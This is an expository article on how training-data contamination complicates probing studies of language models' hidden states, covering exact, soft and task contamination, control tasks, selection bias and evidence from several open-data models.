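# Data contamination in probing studies of open language models, and how researchers choose clean tasks

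## Probing, in-context evaluation and contamination

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers use probing to find out what the network has computed. They test whether they can recover a fact about the text, such as a word's part of speech or where an object in a story has ended up, from the numbers inside the network. Data contamination is the presence, in a model's training text, of material from tests that researchers later give it. Contamination matters for probing because a model that has already seen a puzzle with its answer can recall the answer. Researchers who probe the model on that puzzle may then learn little about how it handles new ones.

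### Reading a hidden state

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically a few thousand long. The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds something to each vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step out in full; in simplified form it is

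h(layer n) = h(layer n − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

where the attention step brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward step transforms each token's vector on its own. "Activations" is the general word for all the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text, in contrast to its weights, which training has fixed. A hidden state is the vector h for one token after one layer. A model with 32 layers that reads a 50-token story produces 1,600 of them, and the experimenter has to decide which to look at.

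This three-sentence story is adapted from the opening example of *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021): "There is an old key in the chest. There is an apple on the table. You pick up the key." At the end, you have the key and the chest is empty, though the story never mentions an empty chest. The question for a probing study is whether the hidden state at the end of the story contains the key's location.

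To find out, the experimenter has a program write several thousand stories of this sort and record where everything ends up. She runs each story through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and saves one hidden state h, say the one at the last token in a middle layer. She labels each saved vector with the true location of the key, then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. The probe is usually linear, ŷ = g(Wh + b), where training sets W and b, and g turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the possible locations. She judges the probe by its accuracy on stories it was not trained on.

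The experimenter has to take the hidden state from late in the text, because in a model that processes text strictly left to right, as the Llama models do, the state at "key" in the first sentence cannot contain anything about the third. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the last token before the full stop in texts such as "The cup is above the table", and their linear probes recovered the spatial relation from a Llama 3.2 model almost perfectly. This is an easier test than the key story, because the sentence states the relation explicitly.

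Li and colleagues ran the harder version on transcripts from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games, using two older models, BART and T5. Their probe classified statements such as "the chest contains the key" as true, false or undetermined. On T5, it got every statement right for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8% for guessing the most frequent final state without a language model. On a stricter measure, which counts a story only if every statement about its world is classified correctly, the probe scored 53.8% and the guess 1.8%, while the same kind of probe on a network with random weights scored 11.3%. The evidence is the probe's lead over these baselines, since its accuracy means little without them.

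A probe with enough parameters may also memorise which words go with which labels, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe rather than the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised. They train the same probe again on random labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtract that accuracy from the real one. Linear probes tend to do better on this measure than more complex ones, which is a good reason to keep probes simple. The check works best for properties of single words, and it is less clear how to extend it to something like the location of a key after three sentences. It also deals only with memorisation by the probe, and no choice of probe can undo what the language model memorised during training.

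A successful probe shows that information can be recovered from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it to produce its next word. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers, information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Belinkov reports that he and two co-workers trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help those models with their task, but a probe could still learn to predict it. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

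To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, experimenters alter the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes to match. They may delete the direction the probe relies on or swap in activations from a different text. When Li and colleagues gave T5 spliced activations that should represent two beakers as empty, 75% of its continuations were consistent with both being empty, compared with at most 38% without the splice. Some researchers now include causal use in the definition of a world representation. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts something as a world representation only if a probe can recover it and it contributes causally to the model's predictions.

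### Two ways of getting a model to do a task

A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, by training on a very large body of it, but an experimenter can give it a task in the prompt. In-context evaluation tests a model through its prompt alone, without changing its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains just the instructions ("Read the story and say where the key is"), and a few-shot prompt adds a handful of stories with their answers. The model doesn't retain what it picks up from those examples after the prompt is removed.

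A researcher can also train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, she collects worked examples, often thousands, each a story with its correct answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more probable. A probe on the hidden states then describes the fine-tuned model, not the original.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BART and T5 on game transcripts before probing, so their probes might have found information that the fine-tuning had added. They therefore repeated the experiment with either fine-tuning or pretraining removed. On the strict whole-story measure, T5 scored 53.8% with both and 38.9% without fine-tuning. The best network with fine-tuning but no pretraining scored 14.4%. They credit most of the effect to pretraining, which seems right, though fine-tuning clearly contributed.

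In-context evaluation is attractive for probing because it leaves the model unaltered, so the hidden states are those of the model as its developers released it. But the experimenter doesn't know where the model's skill came from, whereas when she fine-tunes a model, she has a file of the examples. A model that answers correctly from a prompt may have worked the task out from the instructions, or it may be drawing on something in a training text of perhaps trillions of tokens that she has never seen.

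### Open weights and open data

Researchers need access to a model's network to read its hidden states. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A closed model takes in text through an interface and returns text. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues know of no closed model that gives outsiders access to its internal states, so outside researchers cannot probe one.

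An open-data model is an open-weight model whose developer has also published the training text. Most of the familiar open-weight families do not qualify. *Test of Time* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen among those released without their training data, which makes it impossible to prove whether a given document was included. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as families with public weights and training text. With one of these, a researcher can search the training text for a test puzzle. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used the open-data model Olmo 3 for this reason in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. If the training text had been secret, they could not have ruled out that the model had already trained on the examples they meant to use.

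Contamination can be hard to rule out even when the training data is open. Searching so much text by meaning is laborious, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of the data behind Olmo 3's base model, along with all of the fine-tuning data. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of English and French models, points out that repeating a large training run is so expensive that outsiders can hardly verify that a model was trained on the data its developer published.

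A model's ability also matters. *Instella* (2025), which introduces a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, reports that earlier fully open models of that size trailed the best open-weight models by a considerable margin on hard benchmarks, including one of school mathematics. Its developers present their model as closing this gap, but they are not neutral judges. This gap is a problem for probing because the open-weight model that does a task best may have been trained on text that nobody outside the company can read.

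### Exact, soft and task contamination

Suppose a researcher wants to test models on this puzzle. Ana, Ben and Cleo live in three houses in a row. Ben lives in the middle house, Cleo lives to the right of Ben, and there is a cat in the leftmost house. Whose cat is it? (Ana's.)

Exact contamination means that the training text contains the puzzle word for word, along with its answer. It can happen by accident, for instance when a web crawl picks up a file of test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training contained verbatim copies of about half the problems in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles much like this one.

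Now suppose that the training text contains a reworded version of the puzzle: "Of three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ben has the house between the other two, and Cleo's is on his right. The house at the left end has a cat. Who owns it?" This is soft contamination, as a French translation would be. Developers' usual data-cleaning filters miss it because they search for runs of words that appear in both the training text and the test. Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a text with the same meaning "in some sense", and they need the qualification because the boundary is not sharp. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, about whether it is still the same puzzle if the training text has Dev, Eli and Fay on three boats with a parrot, and the clues and the solution otherwise correspond.

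Task contamination is broader and includes training on other problems of the same type as the test item. In this case, the training text has no version of the Ana puzzle, but it has many other puzzles about people in rows of houses, with worked solutions and different names, clues and answers. The model has been trained on this type of puzzle, so an evaluation that treats the type as new to it is mistaken. The same search also found examples of task contamination. Many of the closest matches to ZebraLogic were "Einstein riddles" from the web, which were similar to the benchmark's problems but not copies of them.

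Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count a leak as contamination only if it gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. They call practice on other examples of the task "prior task understanding" and accept it as legitimate, though they concede that it may break the assumption behind a zero-shot test. Their definition is sensible for ranking models on a benchmark, but too narrow for finding out whether a model worked out a rule from its prompt. In their own experiments, they gave GPT-2 Large extra training either on the test items or on other items from the same dataset, and then fine-tuned it on the task. On summarisation the two versions mostly scored about the same, so practising the task helped about as much as seeing the test items. GPT-2 is an old and small model, and the fine-tuning makes the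 result hard to apply to prompting, but the result still suggests that a definition excluding such practice would miss much of what worries someone running a probe.

A researcher planning a probing study wants a task that the model can do but has not seen in training, and these requirements tend to conflict. If the model cannot do the task, that alone could explain why a probe finds nothing. If the model succeeds straight away from a prompt, the researcher has reason to suspect that the task, or something very close to it, was in the training text, which outsiders cannot inspect for most open-weight models. Researchers can instead invent a puzzle, as Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) did in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* with a task about moving objects between containers. This makes earlier exposure much less likely, but the model may be bad at a task it has never seen.

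## How earlier exposure changes what a probing result means

A model can reach a correct answer in several ways, and the meaning of a probing result depends on which one it used. Suppose the prompt places a few similar puzzles, with their answers, before the puzzle about Ana, Ben and Cleo. Where Ana lives is not stated, so a solver has to work out that she has the leftmost house before concluding that the cat is hers. Ana's house is an intermediate quantity, an unstated value that a solver needs to reach the answer. Researchers probe for such quantities because finding one seems to show that the model worked the answer out.

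### Recalling the item

If the training text contained the puzzle with its answer, the model may go straight from the wording to "Ana". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes this kind of shortcut for questions that join two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born. A model that learned the facts separately (Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing) has to find Hay first. But the paper suggests that if the facts appeared together in training, the model can learn to go directly from Russ to Showing. A probe for Hay, the "bridge entity", might then find nothing.

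In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a set of two-fact questions meant to block shortcuts. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, where the year is the "bridge entity" linking the two facts. They couldn't see the models' training data, so they searched about 4.8 billion public documents instead and discarded every question whose subject and answer occurred together in any of them. They also excluded answers that a model could guess with the subject removed. Measured ability was about a third of that on a similar set of questions built without these precautions. In Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, the bridge entity appeared more often for questions that pass through a country, which the best models usually got right, than for questions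 that pass through a year, which they mostly got wrong. However, this compares types of question, not recalled items with new ones. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports a more direct comparison, in which models skipped the bridge entity entirely on questions prone to shortcuts.

Models can compute an intermediate quantity even when they give a memorised answer, so its absence is not a reliable mark of recall. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on two-fact questions after replacing 5% of the training answers with wrong ones. No valid reasoning leads to those answers, so a model that gives them must have memorised them. The models memorised the wrong answers but still computed the right ones internally. In the addition model, the researchers applied the final output step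 to an earlier layer (the "logit lens" technique). Layer 2 gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time. One layer later, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%. In the two-fact model, erasing the bridge entity, which links the two facts, from the activations also damaged the memorised answers, though less than it damaged answers that the model had to work out.

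Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, followed an eight-layer model through training on artificial two-fact questions. Early on, the model had memorised the training questions and could answer almost no new ones. At that stage, the experimenters could already decode the bridge entity from a middle layer 92.1% of the time. But when they moved that hidden state into a different question, the answer almost never changed as it should have if the model were using the bridge entity. A likely reason the entity could still be decoded is that the training data also contained the single facts, which required the model to have it ready at that point in the text.

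So a probe may succeed or fail on an item the model recalls. Both experiments used tiny models with plenty of data for learning the underlying rule. It is unclear how often a large model would behave the same way if its web training data included one puzzle.

### Recognising a task and learning one

A model may never have seen the Ana puzzle and still have practised hundreds like it. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways of using the worked examples in a prompt. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the labels, regardless of which label goes with which input, and then applying what training taught about it. If x₁, x₂, … are the example inputs and y₁, y₂, … their labels, a model that relies on recognition alone satisfies

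p(y | x_test, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = p(y | x_test, the xᵢ, the yᵢ)

which means that shuffling the labels among the examples makes no difference to its answer. Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" suggest sentiment classification even if every label is wrong. Task learning means picking up from the pairs a mapping that training did not supply.

Pan and colleagues ran three families of models on 16 classification datasets to separate these abilities. When the labels in a prompt are random, only recognition can help. With eight randomly labeled examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points, and scores stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer. In another condition, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as numbers, which they reassigned for each prompt. Scores then rose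 with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with the ordinary labels. Scores improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Success with arbitrary symbols is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the inputs are still film reviews, and a model could recognise sentiment and learn only that 1 stands for "positive". Pan and colleagues concede that a model may be matching the pattern in the examples to something from pre-training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. The distinction between recognition and learning still seems real, since Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pre-training. But a single model can use both on the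 same prompt.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) shows what the difference can look like inside a network. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences from Markov chains with ten states. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, so a table of transition probabilities describes the chain completely. Before training, the researchers drew a fixed number of chains, K, and generated sequences from them.

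When K was small, the network stored the tables in its weights and used the prompt to identify which chain it was looking at. Gibson and colleagues call the circuit that does this a task recognition head. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the encodings into one vector φ, and combines φ with the current state to produce a prediction:

φₙ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

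Here s₁, s₂, … are the states, λ is the encoding, and ψ is the feed-forward step that retrieves the stored probabilities. When the experimenters replaced φ with the vector from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to that chain's table.

With more chains, the network formed a different circuit, called a statistical induction head. This circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt and averages what came next, so it works on chains that were not in the training data. The switch happened at about 94 chains in this set-up. Above that number, the network generalised at first, but with up to an estimated 7,000 chains it would drift back towards the stored tables if trained long enough.

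The natural intermediate quantity here is the set of transition frequencies in the prompt. A probe for these frequencies in φ could score well on familiar chains even if the network wasn't tracking them, because identifying the chain is enough to determine its transition table. Gibson and colleagues therefore trained their frequency decoder on sequences from unfamiliar chains. They also compared φ with vectors they had optimised to encode either the frequencies or the chain's identity. They found that φ encoded the chain's identity.

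Deleting test items from the training data may not be enough to remove the effects of contamination, because the recognition circuit works on sequences the network has never seen, as long as they come from a chain it knows. Similarly, a model that recognises logic-grid puzzles may compute Ana's house for an entirely new puzzle, and a probe may find it. That result is evidence about how the model handles that type of puzzle, but poor evidence that it can build a representation of a new kind of situation from a description. Finding the circuit doesn't settle whether the model can do this either, because Gibson and colleagues showed in a simplified network that the same design can generalise if training is diverse enough and φ is large enough to hold the whole table.

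Researchers can sometimes detect more directly that a large model recognizes a task. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) describes searching inside the model for words that name the task, such as "capital" after an example that pairs Germany with Berlin. The search found such words for only some datasets, so finding none would be weak evidence that a task is new to the model.

The best evidence of task learning is an intermediate quantity that changes when the experimenter changes the rule. Suppose the answer in every prompt example is the person who lives farthest from the cat. The right answer to the Ana puzzle is then Cleo, and to reach it the model has to work out, without saying so, that the cat is Ana's. If a probe detects Ana as the owner while the model answers "Cleo", the model is unlikely to be recalling the published answer, though it may still have learned to solve such puzzles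 in training.

### Copying a pattern from the prompt

The model might also get the puzzle right without reasoning about houses. If the first-named person is the answer in every example, a model that copies this pattern will output "Ana", and its hidden states need not encode Ana's house. A probe could still appear to find the house if the first-named person usually lives on the left in the probe's training puzzles, because the probe could then predict the house from the order of the names. Shuffling the names would expose both problems.

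Copying is sometimes a valid way to do a task. The statistical induction head predicts by averaging what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which is the correct rule for a Markov chain. Copying becomes a confound when the researcher is testing for something richer, such as a map of a graph that the model has seen only as a list of steps, and repeating earlier steps gives the same answer.

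Models can also mix methods within one answer. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several interleaved number series, each marked with a label that changed from prompt to prompt. When a label reappeared, the models had to resume the right series. They used the label to predict the first value but largely ignored it from the second value on, when the latest observation was enough to identify the series. They used completely distinct circuits for the first and second predictions. A probe at the first token of an answer may therefore measure a different process from a probe one token later.

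### Selection and pooling

A researcher who needs a task that the model can do will usually try out candidates and keep the ones on which it succeeds. This favours contaminated tasks. For example, if 40 of 100 candidates are contaminated, and the model solves 80% of those but only 10% of the 60 clean ones, the researcher keeps 32 contaminated tasks and 6 clean ones. Contaminated tasks then make up 84% of the tasks kept, compared with 40% of the candidates.

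In general, screening for success multiplies the odds of contamination by the ratio of the two success rates:

(40 / 60) × (80 / 10) = 32 / 6

The effect disappears only if the model does equally well on both groups. If the ratio were 3 instead of 8, 67% of the selected tasks would still be contaminated. Yang and colleagues found a gap of roughly that size when they took precautions against shortcuts. Their comparison is only a loose guide, because shortcuts are not quite the same as contamination and Yang and colleagues also tightened the scoring. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) summarises another reason to take the problem seriously. Golchin and colleagues found that when worked examples improved on a prompt without them, performance correlated very strongly with memorisation.

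Contamination can also vary within a task. In a second invented example, a model recalls 60% of the items in a test set and has to work out the rest. A probe with two possible outputs, for which guessing would score 50%, is right on 95% of the recalled items and 55% of the others. Its overall accuracy is

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 55% = 79%

which looks like a solid result. On the clean items, which are the ones that bear on whether the model can represent a new situation, the probe does little better than a coin. A high score on recalled items is plausible if, for instance, the model memorised a worked solution that states where everyone lives.

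The error can also go the other way. If the model recalls answers without computing the intermediate quantity, the probe might score 55% on recalled items and 95% on clean ones, for an overall 71%, and the researcher would underestimate what the model does on new puzzles. Reporting the groups separately would fix both errors, provided the researcher can tell which items the model recalled. She should also train a separate probe on the clean items, because a probe trained mostly on recalled ones may have learned to detect something other than the intermediate quantity. Using only two groups is still a simplification. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that an exact copy, a paraphrase, the source document for a question and a later discussion of the benchmark inflate scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees.

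### What control tasks can detect

Hewitt and Liang's random-label check, the usual safeguard against memorisation in probing, doesn't help with earlier exposure. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), they applied it to part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. Their control task assigns each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every context, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real tags minus its score on the random ones.

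They ran this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have memorised almost everything. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity.

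*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which give each word one random tag, don't resemble language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Researchers still use control tasks, with adjustments. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis, on versions of Llama and Qwen, outperformed this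 control.

None of these controls can detect whether a model has memorized the test. The experimenter draws or shuffles the control labels after training, so the model can't have memorized them, but it may have memorized the true solution to a contaminated puzzle. Suppose that in the pooling example a control probe scores 52% on both groups of items. Selectivity is then 43 points on the recalled items and 3 on the clean ones, so the contaminated items pass the check. This fits how Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity, as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, because a memorized solution is encoded in the hidden states. A network with random weights, the other common baseline, has the same limitation. It hasn't been trained on any data, so a trained model's lead over it includes any gain from memorization. To detect memorization, the researcher has to change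 the items and not just the labels.

### Failure, success and fine-tuning

If a researcher writes new items for a new task and the model fails at it, a probe that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The model may have no representation of the situation, or it may have processed the instructions incorrectly and never started on the problem. In the second case, the result is little evidence about what the model could represent if it had started. A probe that does find the intermediate quantity is more informative, but since the model failed the task, the researcher still doesn't know whether it can use that quantity.

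A researcher could use only the items the model gets right, but there may be too few. Yang and colleagues checked two-fact questions against the complete training data of OLMo 7B, an open-data model, to make sure that the subject and the answer never appeared together. On 110 questions, the model got both facts right at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It combined the facts successfully on 13 of them. This is good evidence that some reasoning of this kind happens, but 13 items are too few to train a probe on.

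If a model succeeds at a task given in the prompt, it may be using an ability it learned in training rather than learning the task from the prompt. Researchers usually can't search the training text to find out which. Ye and colleagues give this as a reason for training their own models from scratch.

Fine-tuning avoids much of both problems because the model can learn a task that is new to it. But training strengthens whatever helps produce the right answers, so if tracking Ana's house helps, the model may start tracking it because of the training. The probe then shows that the model can acquire the representation, not that it already had it. Fine-tuning may also leave unrelated traces in the activations. Probing before and after fine-tuning helps, as it did for Li and colleagues, but if the model can't yet do the task, the "before" measurement is the same hard-to-interpret null result.

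A researcher who wants to know how a model interprets a new situation must therefore choose which of these doubts to accept. The doubt from fine-tuning on a new task seems the most manageable, since she can at least inspect the examples.

### When exposure does not matter

One could reasonably reply that exposure is harmless if researchers only want to know what a model represents, not how it came to do so. Everything a language model represents was learned in training. When a probe recovers parts of speech, nobody objects that the model was trained on a great deal of English. Similarly, a researcher monitoring a model on familiar kinds of input can use hidden states that reliably contain an object's location, whether the model learned to track objects from stories or from benchmark puzzles.

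The reply holds as long as the claim covers only the kind of items tested. In the pooling example, the probe recovers the quantity on 79% of that test set, but 55% is the better estimate for a set of new puzzles. The reply also fails when the claim is that the model constructed the representation from the prompt, or that it selected which details of a new situation to keep, because training on the same task could have already fixed that selection.

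Evidence that a model causally uses a representation does not establish the stronger claims either. It does help with the descriptive claim, because the bridge entity that Ye and colleagues decoded during the memorisation phase was apparently unused, and only an intervention could reveal that. But when Du and colleagues erased the bridge entity from their model, answers that the model had certainly memorised also got worse. A model can therefore represent an intermediate quantity and depend on it while giving a memorised answer.

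## How much in-context success depends on earlier exposure

Contamination does more damage to a probing study when more of the model's in-context success comes from earlier exposure. No single experiment settles how large that share is. It differs a lot between tasks and model families, and some of the best-known evidence is about models that are now old.

### Datasets older and newer than the model

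A model's training text should not contain a dataset released after the developer finished collecting that text. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, used this to compare how models perform on older and newer datasets. They tested 12 models, five from OpenAI's closed GPT-3 series and seven with open weights, including GPT-J, OPT, BLOOM and the first LLaMA. The tests used 16 classification datasets, some of which involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and one task of turning questions into database queries.

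For the classification datasets, researchers checked whether each model beat the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the most common label. If 70% of the correct answers are "no", always answering "no" scores 70%. The 12 models and 16 datasets make 192 pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before the developer collected the model's training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on datasets that came out before their training data was collected, both with instructions alone and with a few worked examples.

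Li and Flanigan then dropped five of the 56 newer pairs because the model could produce examples of the task on request, which suggested that it had already been exposed to the task. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51 pairs (2%), which paired an early GPT-3 model with a dataset about sentiment in news articles.

Li and Flanigan tested whether newer datasets are harder. After removing tasks known to be difficult for language models, they found no relation between a dataset's release date and the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on it (R² = 0.001). This is a good control, but one of the removed tasks involved tracking shuffled objects, which is close to what many probing studies use. The result therefore applies to fairly simple classification and may not carry over to tasks with a changing world state.

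The 2% figure is also a poor guide to current models, since the newest of the 12 models came out in March 2023. On datasets from before 2021, the open-weight models averaged around the majority baseline, so they were weak even where they could have seen the data. Their failure on newer datasets may be due as much to this weakness as to the lack of exposure. The gap between older and newer datasets is more informative than the 2% figure because it compares each model with itself.

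Release dates are not a perfect safeguard either. Later GPT-3 models did notably well on FOMC, a financial dataset released after OpenAI had collected their training data. The dataset's creators had tested it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used the data from those tests in later updates. Running an open-weight model locally avoids this kind of leak because the prompts never reach the developer.

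Li and Flanigan's other evidence is harder to interpret. They searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models derived from LLaMA, for examples of each task. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of a sentiment task on which Alpaca did 14.6% better than LLaMA. But Alpaca also did 24.2% better on a dataset for which they found no examples. On the database task, they counted how often a model reproduced an item from the dataset word for word, including table names that the prompt had left out. This count correlated strongly with accuracy across models (0.88). But stronger models may both memorize more and write better queries. Li and Flanigan concede that they could not determine how much of the improvement came from contamination.

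### What examples in the prompt bring back

A few-shot prompt can also help a model recall text that it would not have recalled from the instructions alone. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, measured this in GPT-4. They took 200 items from each of four datasets, cut each item off 60% to 80% of the way through, and asked the model to complete it exactly as it appeared in the dataset. They counted an item as memorised if the completion exactly or nearly matched the original. GPT-4 judged the matches, and people checked its judgments.

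They then put other items from the same dataset into the prompt, each with its two parts and its label. GPT-4 completed between 11% and 16.5% of the items with no examples, and between 24% and 75% with 200 examples, depending on the dataset. On two of the datasets, nearly all the increase came with the first 25 examples. Removing the labels made little difference on three of the four datasets, so most of the increase on those three came from the text of the examples.

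Some of these completions may not have come from memory. In WNLI, the dataset with the 75% figure, the second sentence often restates part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun. After "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", the expected completion is "Pete is very successful." A model given 25 such pairs could learn the pattern and complete a new pair correctly. Some of the increase may therefore come from learning from the prompt, which the test was supposed to exclude.

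Golchin and colleagues also measured GPT-4's accuracy on the actual tasks with 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 examples, and correlated it with the share of items the model had completed. In the set-up closest to an ordinary few-shot prompt, the correlations were 1.00 for WNLI, 0.91 for TREC, 0.88 for DBpedia and −0.30 for RTE. Examples improved accuracy over a prompt without them on the first three datasets but not on RTE.

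These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each seems to rest on only five points, one for each number of examples, and with five points a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Accuracy and completion could also both rise with the number of examples for unrelated reasons. For example, more examples could make the task's format clearer and the dataset easier to recognise. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary memorisation while keeping the prompt fixed.

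Comparing items comes closer to showing how much in-context success depends on earlier exposure. With the same number of examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was nearly always more accurate on the items it could complete than on those it couldn't. However, the items a model memorises may also be easier or more typical.

The experiment can't show how common the problem is, because Golchin and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that earlier tests had found in GPT-4's training data. But it gives researchers a reason to be careful about taking worked examples from the same public dataset as their test items, since those examples may do more than explain the task.

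### Patterns made from random tokens

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues tested whether models succeed with prompts only by recall. If so, the models would fail on sequences that had never been written down before. The researchers used ten models from the open-data Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They also tested several Llama models.

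Their simplest task is copying. A program draws all the tokens at random and arranges them as

P T R P → T

where P is a pattern of, say, ten tokens, T is the target, and R is filler. After the second P, the model should produce T. Such a sequence is extremely unlikely to have occurred in any training text. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model never scored above 6.5%, but every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters scored 93% or more.

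This is strong evidence that in-context success isn't only recall. It is compatible with the evidence of contamination in ordinary datasets, and Niu and colleagues accept that much of what earlier work called in-context learning was probably memorisation.

The same models did much worse when the pattern was less direct. When the program inserted ten different random tokens into each occurrence of the pattern, accuracy for the largest Pythia model fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, each example in the prompt listed four words and then repeated the one in a certain position, and the model had to infer the position. The largest Pythia model got 90.1% when the right word was the last and 22.4% when it was the second. Guessing among the four words would give 25%, so the model seems not to have found the rule for the second position. Llama 3.1 8B got 40.0%.

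Performance also depended on which tokens were in the pattern. Pythia's tokenizer numbers its tokens roughly from most common to rarest, so Niu and colleagues used a token's number as a stand-in for its frequency in the training data. They drew patterns from successive bands of 1,000 tokens, and accuracy on the copying task fell as the tokens got rarer. For the largest model, the correlation between token number and accuracy was −0.76. They conclude that the models aren't running a symbolic algorithm that works the same way for all tokens.

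In the largest model, copying also developed earlier in training for common tokens than for rare ones. It first worked to a meaningful extent between steps 512 and 1,000, out of 143,000. The gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed, but it levelled off at around step 20,000 and was about the same for all the model sizes that could do the task. Niu and colleagues infer that more scale is unlikely to close the gap, although they are extrapolating from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

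The decline on rare tokens could occur without any role for memorised sequences. A model may have a poorly trained vector for a token it has seldom met, and so struggle to copy it however well it has learned to copy. Frequency is also only part of the explanation, because the models did better on a control set of common whole words than on any of the bands, even the one with the most frequent tokens. The result still matters to researchers who invent names or objects for a new task, because a failure on strings the model has rarely seen might reflect the strings and not the task.

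The copying task is about as clean as possible, but it would be a bad choice for most probing studies because a model can solve it without representing a situation. These models became unreliable on the tasks that require slightly more than copying. Niu and colleagues also included two tasks that draw on knowledge of the world: translating single words, and giving countries' capitals after the prompt has swapped them. They say they can't guarantee that the relevant information for these two tasks was absent from the training data.

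### Duplicates in an open training corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 directly for contamination. They used a separate model to turn each text into a vector, so texts with similar meanings had similar vectors. For each test problem, they retrieved the closest training texts and checked them for duplicates of the problem. A language model made most of these judgments because there were far too many texts for people to read.

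The results for different benchmarks are not directly comparable because they count different kinds of duplicates. In CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, 77.5% of problems had at least one semantic duplicate among the 100 closest training texts, compared with 100% in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The ZebraLogic figure, about half, counts only exact copies. The CodeForces and ZebraLogic figures have since been revised to 76% and 70%, respectively.

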